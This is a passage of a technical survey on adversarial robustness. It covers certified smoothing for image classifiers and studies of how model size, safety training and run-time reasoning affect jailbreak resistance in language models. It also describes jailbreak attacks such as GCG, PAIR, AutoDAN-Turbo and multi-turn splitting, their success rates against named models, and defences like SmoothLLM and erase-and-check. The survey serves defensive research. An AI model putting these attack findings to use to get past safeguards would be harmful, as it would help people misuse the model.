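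Weakening the guarantee saves even more computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that looks at a single noisy copy. They tune the test on a set of typical clean inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs will both pass the test and have a label that an attacker has flipped. An ImageNet experiment at radius 0.14, with that share set at 5%, gave the following results.

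| Method | Inputs approved | Network runs for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 1 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it fails | 72.35% | 779 on average |

Choosing the label takes another 50 runs in each case. The test that needs fewer runs guarantees nothing about any particular picture, class or group of users. An average error of 5% might be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs, but it would not reassure someone whose pictures an attacker had targeted.

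### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

Some diffusion models can replace the separate classifier. These models take a class name as a second input and denoise the image as if it belonged to that class. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, denoises it once for each class, and compares each result with the original. It repeats this over many noise levels and chooses the class with the smallest weighted average error.

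Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that this classifier has a small Lipschitz constant. Each score is the average of a bounded function over Gaussian noise, which limits how fast the score can change, however steep the network inside is. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels or the network's weights. An untrained network with outputs in the same range would therefore satisfy it too, but the margin between the classes comes from training.

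This Lipschitz certificate is valid, but its radius is small. A class probability cannot exceed 1, which caps the radius at 0.39, and Chen and colleagues measured an average of 0.156. To certify larger radii, they turned to randomized smoothing, which requires a classifier that works on noisy pictures. The standard diffusion classifier is designed for clean ones, so they derived a version that first makes a clean estimate without a class name, then adds more noise to the picture and checks which class name leads the model back to the same estimate.

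This version used one off-the-shelf diffusion model and no data beyond CIFAR-10. On 512 test images, it reached certified accuracies of 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1.0. All three figures are higher than those of Carlini and colleagues, whose classifier used extra training data.

The method takes a huge amount of computation, because each noisy copy requires a run of the network for every class and every noise level. With 10,000 copies, 10 classes and 1,000 noise levels, one picture needs 100 million runs, though Chen and colleagues put the total at a billion. At the speed of the CIFAR-10 pipeline above, 100 million runs would take about 34 hours. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of noise levels and discarded unlikely classes early. Even so, they used only 1,000 copies per picture on ImageNet, with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and certified 32.8% of them at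 radius 1.0.

### Fine-tuning on denoised images

An off-the-shelf classifier has never trained on the slightly wrong pictures that a denoiser produces. Hedayatnia and colleagues show where the error comes from. If the true noise is z and the model's estimate is ẑ, the denoised picture is

x + σ(z − ẑ).

Any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ, so the pictures drift further from the classifier's training data as the noise grows. This mismatch, called covariate shift, helps explain why off-the-shelf models do so much worse at large radii, which need a large σ.

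Carlini and colleagues had already tried the simplest remedy on CIFAR-10, training the classifier a little longer on denoised images. Certified accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.3% at radius 0.25 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0. But some denoised images no longer show the original object, and training on them teaches the classifier to attach a label to the wrong thing.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, leave those images out. They make several denoised copies of each training picture and keep those the classifier still labels correctly. If it labels every copy correctly, they also search for small changes to the copies that push it towards a wrong answer, and train on the changed copies. When they applied this second step to every picture instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 fell from 48% to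 11%, about the level of guessing. On ImageNet, they updated only 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million parameters.

Hedayatnia and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and look for the worst denoising errors. They adjust the noise by gradient ascent until the classifier mislabels the denoised image, then train on the result. The table compares the certified accuracies, in per cent, of the methods that use diffusion models.

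| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 76.7 | 32.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, no fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | 82.2 | 38.2 |
| Jang and colleagues | 71.9 | 60.1 | 39.4 | – | 80.3 | 39.9 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 69.6 | 46.6 |

The highest ImageNet figures, from Hedayatnia and colleagues, come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points. Jang and colleagues used 1,000, as Carlini and colleagues did. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a much weaker classifier on CIFAR-10, which is probably why their figure at 0.25 is low.

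Fine-tuning helps little at small radii and a lot at large ones. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues gained less than one point over the off-the-shelf models at a radius of 0.5, though their classifier was less than a third of the size. At 2.0 they gained ten points. Developers concerned only with perturbations of up to 0.5 therefore lose little by skipping fine-tuning, but those who want certificates at 2.0 or 3.0 still have good reason to train for them.

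### Whether this is ordinary training

Carlini and colleagues present their result as robustness "for free", and in one respect it is. The diffusion model was built to generate pictures, and BEiT was built to classify them. The voting procedure uses both networks as published, so neither needed further training or lost any accuracy for the sake of the certificate.

The denoiser trained on Gaussian noise, the same noise the certificate uses, so one could object that its training was not ordinary. Cohen and colleagues trained a classifier on such noise, and that counts as a targeted defence. The only difference is the purpose. If a camera company had trained a classifier on Gaussian noise to cope with grainy photographs, that classifier would be as easy to certify as Cohen's, and its training would be as ordinary as the denoiser's.

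Purpose is still the right test if the question is how much extra work certified robustness requires, because developers were going to train image generators anyway. An experiment by Carlini and colleagues also suggests that training the generator specifically to improve the certificate would not have helped. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how well a standard vision transformer classified the denoised images.

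| Noise in the denoiser's training | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level used in the test | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| The three levels in the table | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| The full range, as for a generator | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

The denoisers trained on exactly the certificate's noise did worst. Denoisers trained with the usual recipe for an image generator scored 6 to 12 points higher, and they also did better than those trained on all three test noise levels together.

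But the match between generators and certificates is partly luck. Diffusion models happen to use Gaussian noise, which gives good certificates against ℓ2 attacks. Other threats need different noise. For ℓ1 attacks, Salman and colleagues point out that the denoiser would have to train on another distribution, such as uniform noise. That would again be training for a defence. The ℓ2 certificates also guarantee little against ℓ∞ attacks. On an ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 covers changing every colour value by only a third of a 1/255 step. Even a radius of 3.0 covers less than two steps, while the attacks that defeated DINOv2 used changes of three steps.

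The vote is a clearer case of a targeted defence, because someone adds it at run time to resist attacks. It also takes a lot of computation. The certificate covers the whole system of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote. Salman and colleagues point out that it does not cover the original classifier, so a company that serves BEiT on its own gets no protection from it. Adding the denoiser without the vote does not give a certificate either, since an attacker may still find a perturbation that fools the two networks together.

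So ordinary training has produced the parts of a certifiable system, but not a certifiable network. For small ℓ2 perturbations of photographs, developers no longer need to train a model specifically for robustness, but they do need thousands of network runs for every picture they want to certify.

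## Language model size and resistance to jailbreaks

A language model that has only been pretrained has not learned to refuse requests, so a jailbreak has no refusals to bypass. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, and it will continue a dangerous request much as it continues any other text. The embedding attacks on Pythia 160M, for example, tested whether its next-token predictions were stable, not whether it would refuse requests.

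Developers teach models to refuse during safety training, after pretraining, and many add filters that screen prompts and answers. The filters are a targeted defence, as is any training on jailbreak prompts. Released models usually combine ordinary training with such defences, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

Refusals can also be shallow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one experiment in which training on ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another showing that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of an answer. A larger model might learn refusals more thoroughly, but it would still learn them from the same kind of training.

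### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers to separate the effect of size from that of safety training. They used the Pythia family, which has models of ten sizes trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's more capable Qwen2.5 family. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two classes, then trained it on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia classifiers had from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

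The models performed six tasks: spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched (PasswordMatch), and deciding which of two words was longer (WordLength). The attacker could only add a short string of tokens to the text. As in the image tests, the attack success rate excluded examples that the model got wrong without an attack.

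Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack, but not on every task. On IMDB, the strongest attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

The Qwen2.5 results were no clearer. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and the harmlessness task, but not on Spam, with no obvious trend on the helpfulness task. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set, much of it text generated by larger models, also contributed.

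From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, accuracy on clean text rose almost equally on the two tasks, from 86.1% to 95.5% on IMDB and from 87.6% to 96.0% on WordLength. The larger models were harder to attack only on IMDB, so better understanding of the task does not explain the difference.

The attacker's computation had a much more regular effect than the defender's model size. Howe and colleagues fitted the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, to a power of the computation κ spent on the attack:

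odds = cκᵃ.

If a were 0.5, for example, four times the computation would double the odds. Larger models usually had a smaller a, so extra computation helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions. Every attack also has to run the model many times, and each run takes more computation on a larger model, so attacking a larger model always takes more computation, even on a task where it is no harder to fool.

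### Refusals after safety training

Howe and colleagues found a steady trend with model size only when they tested refusals. They gave harmful requests to the versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained as assistants, and used another language model to judge whether each reply answered the request. Attacks on refused requests succeeded less often with each increase in size.

If anything, the comparison favoured the small models. Before any attack, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1% of the requests and the 0.5-billion-parameter model only 55.6%. The small model's attack success rate therefore covers only that 55.6%, which were probably the most blatant requests.

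Howe and colleagues think the trend comes from safety training, because larger models learn more from each example in their adversarial-training experiments. That is plausible, but they did not test it by giving models of different sizes the same refusal training. The public information about Qwen2.5's training is also not detailed enough to rule out jailbreak prompts among its examples. If there were any, part of the improvement would come from a targeted defence.

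A study over a wider range of model sizes found a similar result. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first on their own and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often eight of the models complied.

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18 |
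| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 11 |

The large models resisted jailbreaks better mainly because they were already much less likely to comply with plain requests. On plain requests, the odds that the smallest Qwen2.5 model would comply were 7 times those of the largest. With jailbreak prompts, they were 17 times as high. In the Llama models, the ratio rose from 5 to 9. The jailbreak prompts multiplied every model's odds of complying several times over.

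Factors other than size also matter a great deal. Phi-3.5-mini complied less than half as often as the Llama model closest to it in size, and Mixtral did much worse than the two dense models of about 70 billion parameters. Phi's lead is less certain, because it shrinks considerably if incoherent replies do not count as successful jailbreaks. The gap between small and large models remains under that scoring.

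Pal ran the small models locally at reduced numerical precision and the large ones on commercial services with different settings, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of these differences. Running one model both ways would have shown how much they mattered, but Pal did not do this.

Other studies reached different conclusions about size. Pal reports that HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek, one attack's success rate rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

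In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that size did not significantly predict robustness. Larger models tended to do better (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with only seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its automatic judge had also not been checked against human labels. Attack success rates differed widely even between models of nearly the same size, at 62.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.2% for Llama-3-8B.

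In newer model families, larger and smaller models can differ little in jailbreak resistance. *aiXamine* (2026) scores this resistance out of 100. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters, scored 99.5 and 99.2, and two OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion, scored 87.7 and 91.9. The smaller Qwen model beat GPT-5, which scored 90.2. Size seems to help a model make use of safety training, but the quality of that training can easily matter more.

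### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on attacked examples, which is a targeted defence. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

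Models that gained this robustness usually stayed as accurate on clean text or became more accurate. By contrast, adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate.

Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round took much longer. Any lead in robustness they had at the start stayed the same size. Developers would therefore do better with a large model if they have few attacked examples, but with a small model if they have limited computing time.

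Size mattered more when the attack used in testing differed from the one used in training. The models had trained against attack strings at the end of a text. When the string appeared nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably robust. When models trained on a weak attack and faced a strong one in testing, small models gained more robustness than large ones, though the strong attack still succeeded on most examples.

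So larger models are better at extending a defence to attacks slightly different from those it covered. Similarly, the same dithering defence worked better on larger DINOv2 models.

### The offence-defence balance

Attackers and defenders both get more computation over time, so Howe and colleagues asked which side benefits more. For each size of Pythia, they plotted the computation D that the defender had spent on adversarial training against the computation A that an attacker needed, per input, to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

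A = kDˢ,

where k sets the height of the line. With a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double A each time the defender doubled D. On the Spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of model.

Suppose that one model's curve has a slope of 0.8, a value chosen here only for illustration. If the defender doubles D ten times, spending 1,024 times as much, the attacker needs

2^(0.8 × 10) = 2⁸ = 256

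times as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker whose budget has also grown 1,024-fold now has four times what is needed, and the success rate rises above 2%. The defence has made attacks far more expensive in absolute terms, but it has still lost ground to an attacker whose budget grows equally fast.

Increasing model size changes k. The curves for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so the attacker needed more computation for the same amount of computation spent on defence. In the example, a model whose curve lay four times as high would offset the defender's loss. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually require more computation than defending it.

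That is a long extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion parameters. It also assumes that the attacker uses the method the defender trained against, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack or its position changed. A more efficient form of adversarial training could improve the slopes, and Howe and colleagues suggest methods that perturb a model's internal activations.

Adversarial training is done once and protects every later input, while A is the compute needed to attack one input. This favours the defender until someone finds a jailbreak that works on many requests, because the attacker can then reuse it instead of searching for a new one each time.

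Before adversarial training, an attack using one millionth of Pythia's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time on Spam. For the largest model, that is only about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take less than four minutes on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. After adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

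### More reasoning at run time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that larger pretraining runs without adversarial training had brought little or no robustness. But o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in text before they answer, became more robust to many kinds of attack when they were allowed to reason for longer. In some areas, the extra reasoning did not help.

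Developers already have models reason for longer because it improves ordinary answers. When longer reasoning also helps a model resist attacks, the robustness is a by-product of efforts to improve accuracy. The same was true when better image generators improved smoothing certificates.

The benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found similar gains in open reasoning models, but when attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. As an illustration, if each visible step had a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps would do so about 10% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about 63% of the time, even if every final answer were a refusal.

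Extra reasoning may also depend on a model already having some robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared models that read both images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. Extra computation at run time improved robustness most in the models that were already robust. The paper attributes this to reasoning being more helpful when the attacked input resembles something in the training data. If the same holds for jailbreaks, longer reasoning would help a model with a targeted defence more than a model without one.

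### Jailbreak tests of current models

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading closed models, and outside testers can usually test a model only together with its filters. Test results for these systems therefore cannot show how much size contributes to jailbreak resistance. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index, at least distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the service around it.

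The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding them is taking more effort for some models and some kinds of request. AISI measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team has worked on this with most of the leading laboratories, attributes the added difficulty to dedicated engineering.

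Resistance to jailbreaks differs greatly between companies' models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen by experts (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

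| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Finding no successful attacks in 1,000 random draws is encouraging but does not guarantee robustness, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's toolkit can assemble more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could still work. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

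The previous Claude and GPT models had no universal jailbreaks in these tests either, while the previous Grok had many. Each company's approach to safeguards seems to carry over from one model to the next. Franco (2026) found in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that robustness did not rise with release date among Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attempt gets past a system's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend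 an account long before the fiftieth try. Still, a low success rate per attempt protects much less well against someone who can keep trying than against someone who tries once.

### Safeguards around deployed models

Developers now protect their strongest models with several layers of defence. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the prompt, the model's reasoning and its output, using either the text or the model's internal activations. They note that other developers already use these methods in products.

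Layers help most if they fail on different inputs. Three filters that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same exchanges. Attackers search for these shared failures, so the true rate is probably between the two, and testers have to attack the complete system to measure it.

A filter is a classifier, much like those Howe and colleagues trained. Their results suggest that training a filter on attacked examples will make it harder to fool, at least with similar attacks, but that using a larger filter will not reliably do so.

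Some defences need hardly any computation. Niloy and Rahaman added an instruction reminding the model to refuse harmful requests, however they are phrased. On Mistral-7B, half of the attacks succeeded without the reminder and a tenth with it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder lowered the success rate by 40 points, to 5%. However, they tested only 20 prompts per model, used an automatic judge with known defects, and did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder caused the models to refuse.

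In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He argues that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Anthropic evidently does not expect more capable models to make misuse filters unnecessary.

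## Certificates for language model prompts

A certificate for a language model would prove that the model refuses every prompt within a stated distance of a harmful request. Researchers have mainly tried to build such certificates by adapting randomized smoothing. This is difficult because the distance between two texts is a poor guide to how much their meanings differ.

### Edit distance and meaning

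A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot shift every coordinate slightly, as they could with an image. The usual measure of distance between prompts is the number of tokens that differ. A small change to a photograph's pixels almost never changes what it shows, so a small ball around the photograph is worth certifying. But in text, replacing one word can turn "hack into a corporate network" into the harmless "log into a corporate network", while translating the original into French changes nearly every token and leaves it just as harmful.

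A certified radius can therefore be too large as well as too small. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) annotated 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with the fewest token changes needed to remove the harmful meaning. The average was about 3.1. A perfect judge would change its verdict after about three well-chosen edits, so a model certified to refuse everything within a larger radius would have to refuse some harmless requests too.

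Rewordings lie much further away and are unlimited in number. A ball wide enough to contain a version that differs in every token would also contain every other text of the same length, including harmless ones.

A certificate for one prompt would also not cover a request that an attacker splits across several messages. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four of them refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks. When the attacker spread requests over four turns, the attacks succeeded against those four models in 5% to 76% of conversations, even with a monitor in place.

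### Bounds in embedding space

Gaussian noise works when added to a model's token embeddings. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) adds noise to a text classifier's hidden layers and builds on the ℓ2 certificate of Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose a certificate covers every change whose ℓ2 length is below R in a prompt's embeddings, and replacing one token moves its embedding by a distance D. Replacing r tokens then moves the prompt by D√r, so the certificate covers fewer than (R/D)² replacements. That means three replacements if R is twice D, and none if R is half of D.

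Such a bound would protect against an attacker who perturbs the embeddings directly, as in the experiments on Pythia, and against swaps between tokens with nearly identical embeddings. It would offer little protection against someone who types prompts. Inserting a single word near the start shifts every later token, which can move the prompt further in embedding space than replacing many words. Rewording the prompt usually moves it even further.

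### Guarantees that assume the attack is fragile

Many defences for language models target GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to add to the end of a harmful request. These strings tend to stop working after small changes. SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in 2023, exploits this weakness. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. In the original tests, changing 10% of the characters could reduce GCG's success rate below 1%.

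*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally sets out a certificate for SmoothLLM. The certificate assumes that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change. Given that assumption, the certificate follows from calculating how often SmoothLLM's random changes fall within the string.

If SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character attack string, an average of 10 changes fall within the string, and at least six do in 97.8% of copies. If six changes always defeat the attack, the model refuses almost every copy, and a majority vote over ten copies is practically certain to result in refusal.

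But the certificate assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Whether six changes defeat an attack depends on the attack, which the defender does not control. The definition of k-unstable also covers every possible replacement string, so if an attacker finds two working strings of the same length that differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

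success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters change. In their worked example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve drops below 5% at k = 6, so each altered copy resists the attack with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93%. By their formula, a vote over ten copies would then fail about twice in 100,000 attacks.

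That figure is far too optimistic if attacks differ in how fragile they are. As with smoothing for images, the formula requires a probability for each input, but the curve gives only an average. If 5% of attack prompts survive any random changes and the other 95% never do, the defence fails 5% of the time however many copies it uses. In a separate test, GCG succeeded against SmoothLLM on Llama 2 in 0.8% of cases.

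The type of random change also matters. For SmoothLLM's other method, which replaces a run of consecutive characters, Kumarappan and Mehrotra's fit levels off at 4.3%. Reaching 5% would take 28 changed characters, more than the 24 that SmoothLLM changes in the example. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted values may not apply to other attacks and models. A new attack could therefore invalidate the certificate, even though a certificate is supposed to remove that risk.

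### Disrupting and rewriting the prompt

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) add a second stage to SmoothLLM. Their method changes characters or words at random in copies of the prompt, then repairs each copy by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it, summarising it or rewriting it in some other way. They took the idea from denoised smoothing for images.

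Their guarantee is a statement about voting. If the model refuses a single altered copy with probability α, then N copies produce a majority of refusals with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies and ε = 5%, α must be at least 0.89. The theorem gives no certified radius, and only experiments can show whether α is that high for a given attack. The table gives results for Vicuna in per cent, with accuracy on harmless instructions in the last column. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

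| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | PAIR adapted to the defence | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | – | 38.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Disrupt and rewrite | 0 | 20 | 38 | 22 | 36.7 |

Rewriting restored most of the usefulness SmoothLLM had lost. It also helped against fluent attacks, but PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded far more often than GCG. These results come from a version that trains a small network on jailbreak and harmless prompts to choose the best kind of rewriting, so the method involves targeted training as well as extra computation at run time.

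Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM only on fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios collected from public forums. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On Phi-4, one of the two models that were vulnerable without a defence, the success rate rose from 24% to 38%. They suggest that SmoothLLM's random characters left the meaning intact but disturbed the surface patterns that trigger refusals.

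The increase on Phi-4 may be partly chance, because it is the largest increase in 30 comparisons and the test did not correct for their number. Some other increases are hard to attribute to the defences. For example, DeepSeek-r1's rate rose from 0% to 11% behind a filter that can only block prompts, which should not make a model comply more often. The average is more reliable, and it shows no benefit from SmoothLLM.

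### Guarantees that count edited tokens

A certificate can avoid assumptions about fragility by limiting the location or number of changes an attacker may make. Erase-and-check, from Kumar and colleagues (2023), covers attacks that add up to d tokens to the end of a prompt. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d, and runs a safety filter on every version. One version is the original request, so the system catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request alone. The certified detection rates were 92% and 99% for two filters.

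This guarantee holds for any appended string, but not for a jailbreak spread through the whole prompt. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, the success rate was 13.2% whether the method could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Erase-and-check also rejects many harmless prompts. Lin and colleagues found that it cut the share of instructions that Vicuna followed from 38.1% to 19.3%.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers edits anywhere in the user's text. The method keeps a random k of the N tokens, hides the rest, and has the model decide whether to refuse. It repeats this many times and uses the majority decision.

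Suppose an attacker has changed r tokens. The chance that a random selection misses all of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Whenever the selection misses the edits, the model sees exactly what it would have seen in the original prompt and gives the same answer. The edits can change the answer only in the remaining share of selections, 1 − ρ. If the model refuses a share p of thinned copies of the original, it must refuse at least p − (1 − ρ) of the thinned copies after the attack. The majority still refuses if this exceeds one half, so the condition is

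p > 3/2 − ρ.

Since p cannot exceed 1, ρ must be greater than one half. The numbers below are for N = 50 and k = 10.

| Edited tokens | Chance of missing every edit | Share of copies the model must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | More than 70% |
| 2 | 0.64 | More than 86% |
| 3 | 0.504 | More than 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.40 | Impossible |

The certificate covers at most three edits, and certifying three requires an almost unanimous vote. An ordinary model processes the whole prompt, so k = N and ρ = 0 for any edit, and this method gives it no certificate.

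### Certified radii and usefulness

Cheng and colleagues report much larger radii than this derivation allows. Their theorem requires the model's lead, the share of refusals minus the share of compliant answers, to exceed 1 − 2ρ. But in the proof they derive a threshold of 2(1 − ρ), which is equivalent to the condition above. The theorem's weaker condition guarantees that the model still refuses some copies, but not that it refuses most of them.

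Suppose the method keeps 70% of the tokens in each copy and the attacker changes one token. A model that complies whenever it sees the changed token will comply on 70% of the copies, so a single edit reverses the vote. Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of worst-case model to argue that their bound is tight.

The next table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius the derivation allows for a prompt of any length. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%.

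| Tokens kept | Largest possible radius | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens. At that setting, usefulness is nearly intact, but the method certifies nothing. Elsewhere they report an average radius of 14.6 for the same setting. Even their weaker condition could not produce that average, because with their 100,000 samples it can certify at most seven edits.

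The measured attack success rates do not depend on the theorem. With 70% of tokens kept, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%, compared with 74.3% under SmoothLLM. With 30% kept, it was 68.2%. (The paper describes these accuracies as MMLU scores too, though they do not match those in the table.)

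Low attack success rates against a randomised defence are weak evidence of robustness, because the randomness interferes with the attacker's search. Chen and colleagues attacked several defences with a strengthened version of GCG that optimised 20 added tokens against the complete system. Defences without randomness refused at most 2% of the attacks. SmoothLLM refused 62% to 68%, but Chen and colleagues doubt that it is that robust, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means.

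### Training on thinned prompts

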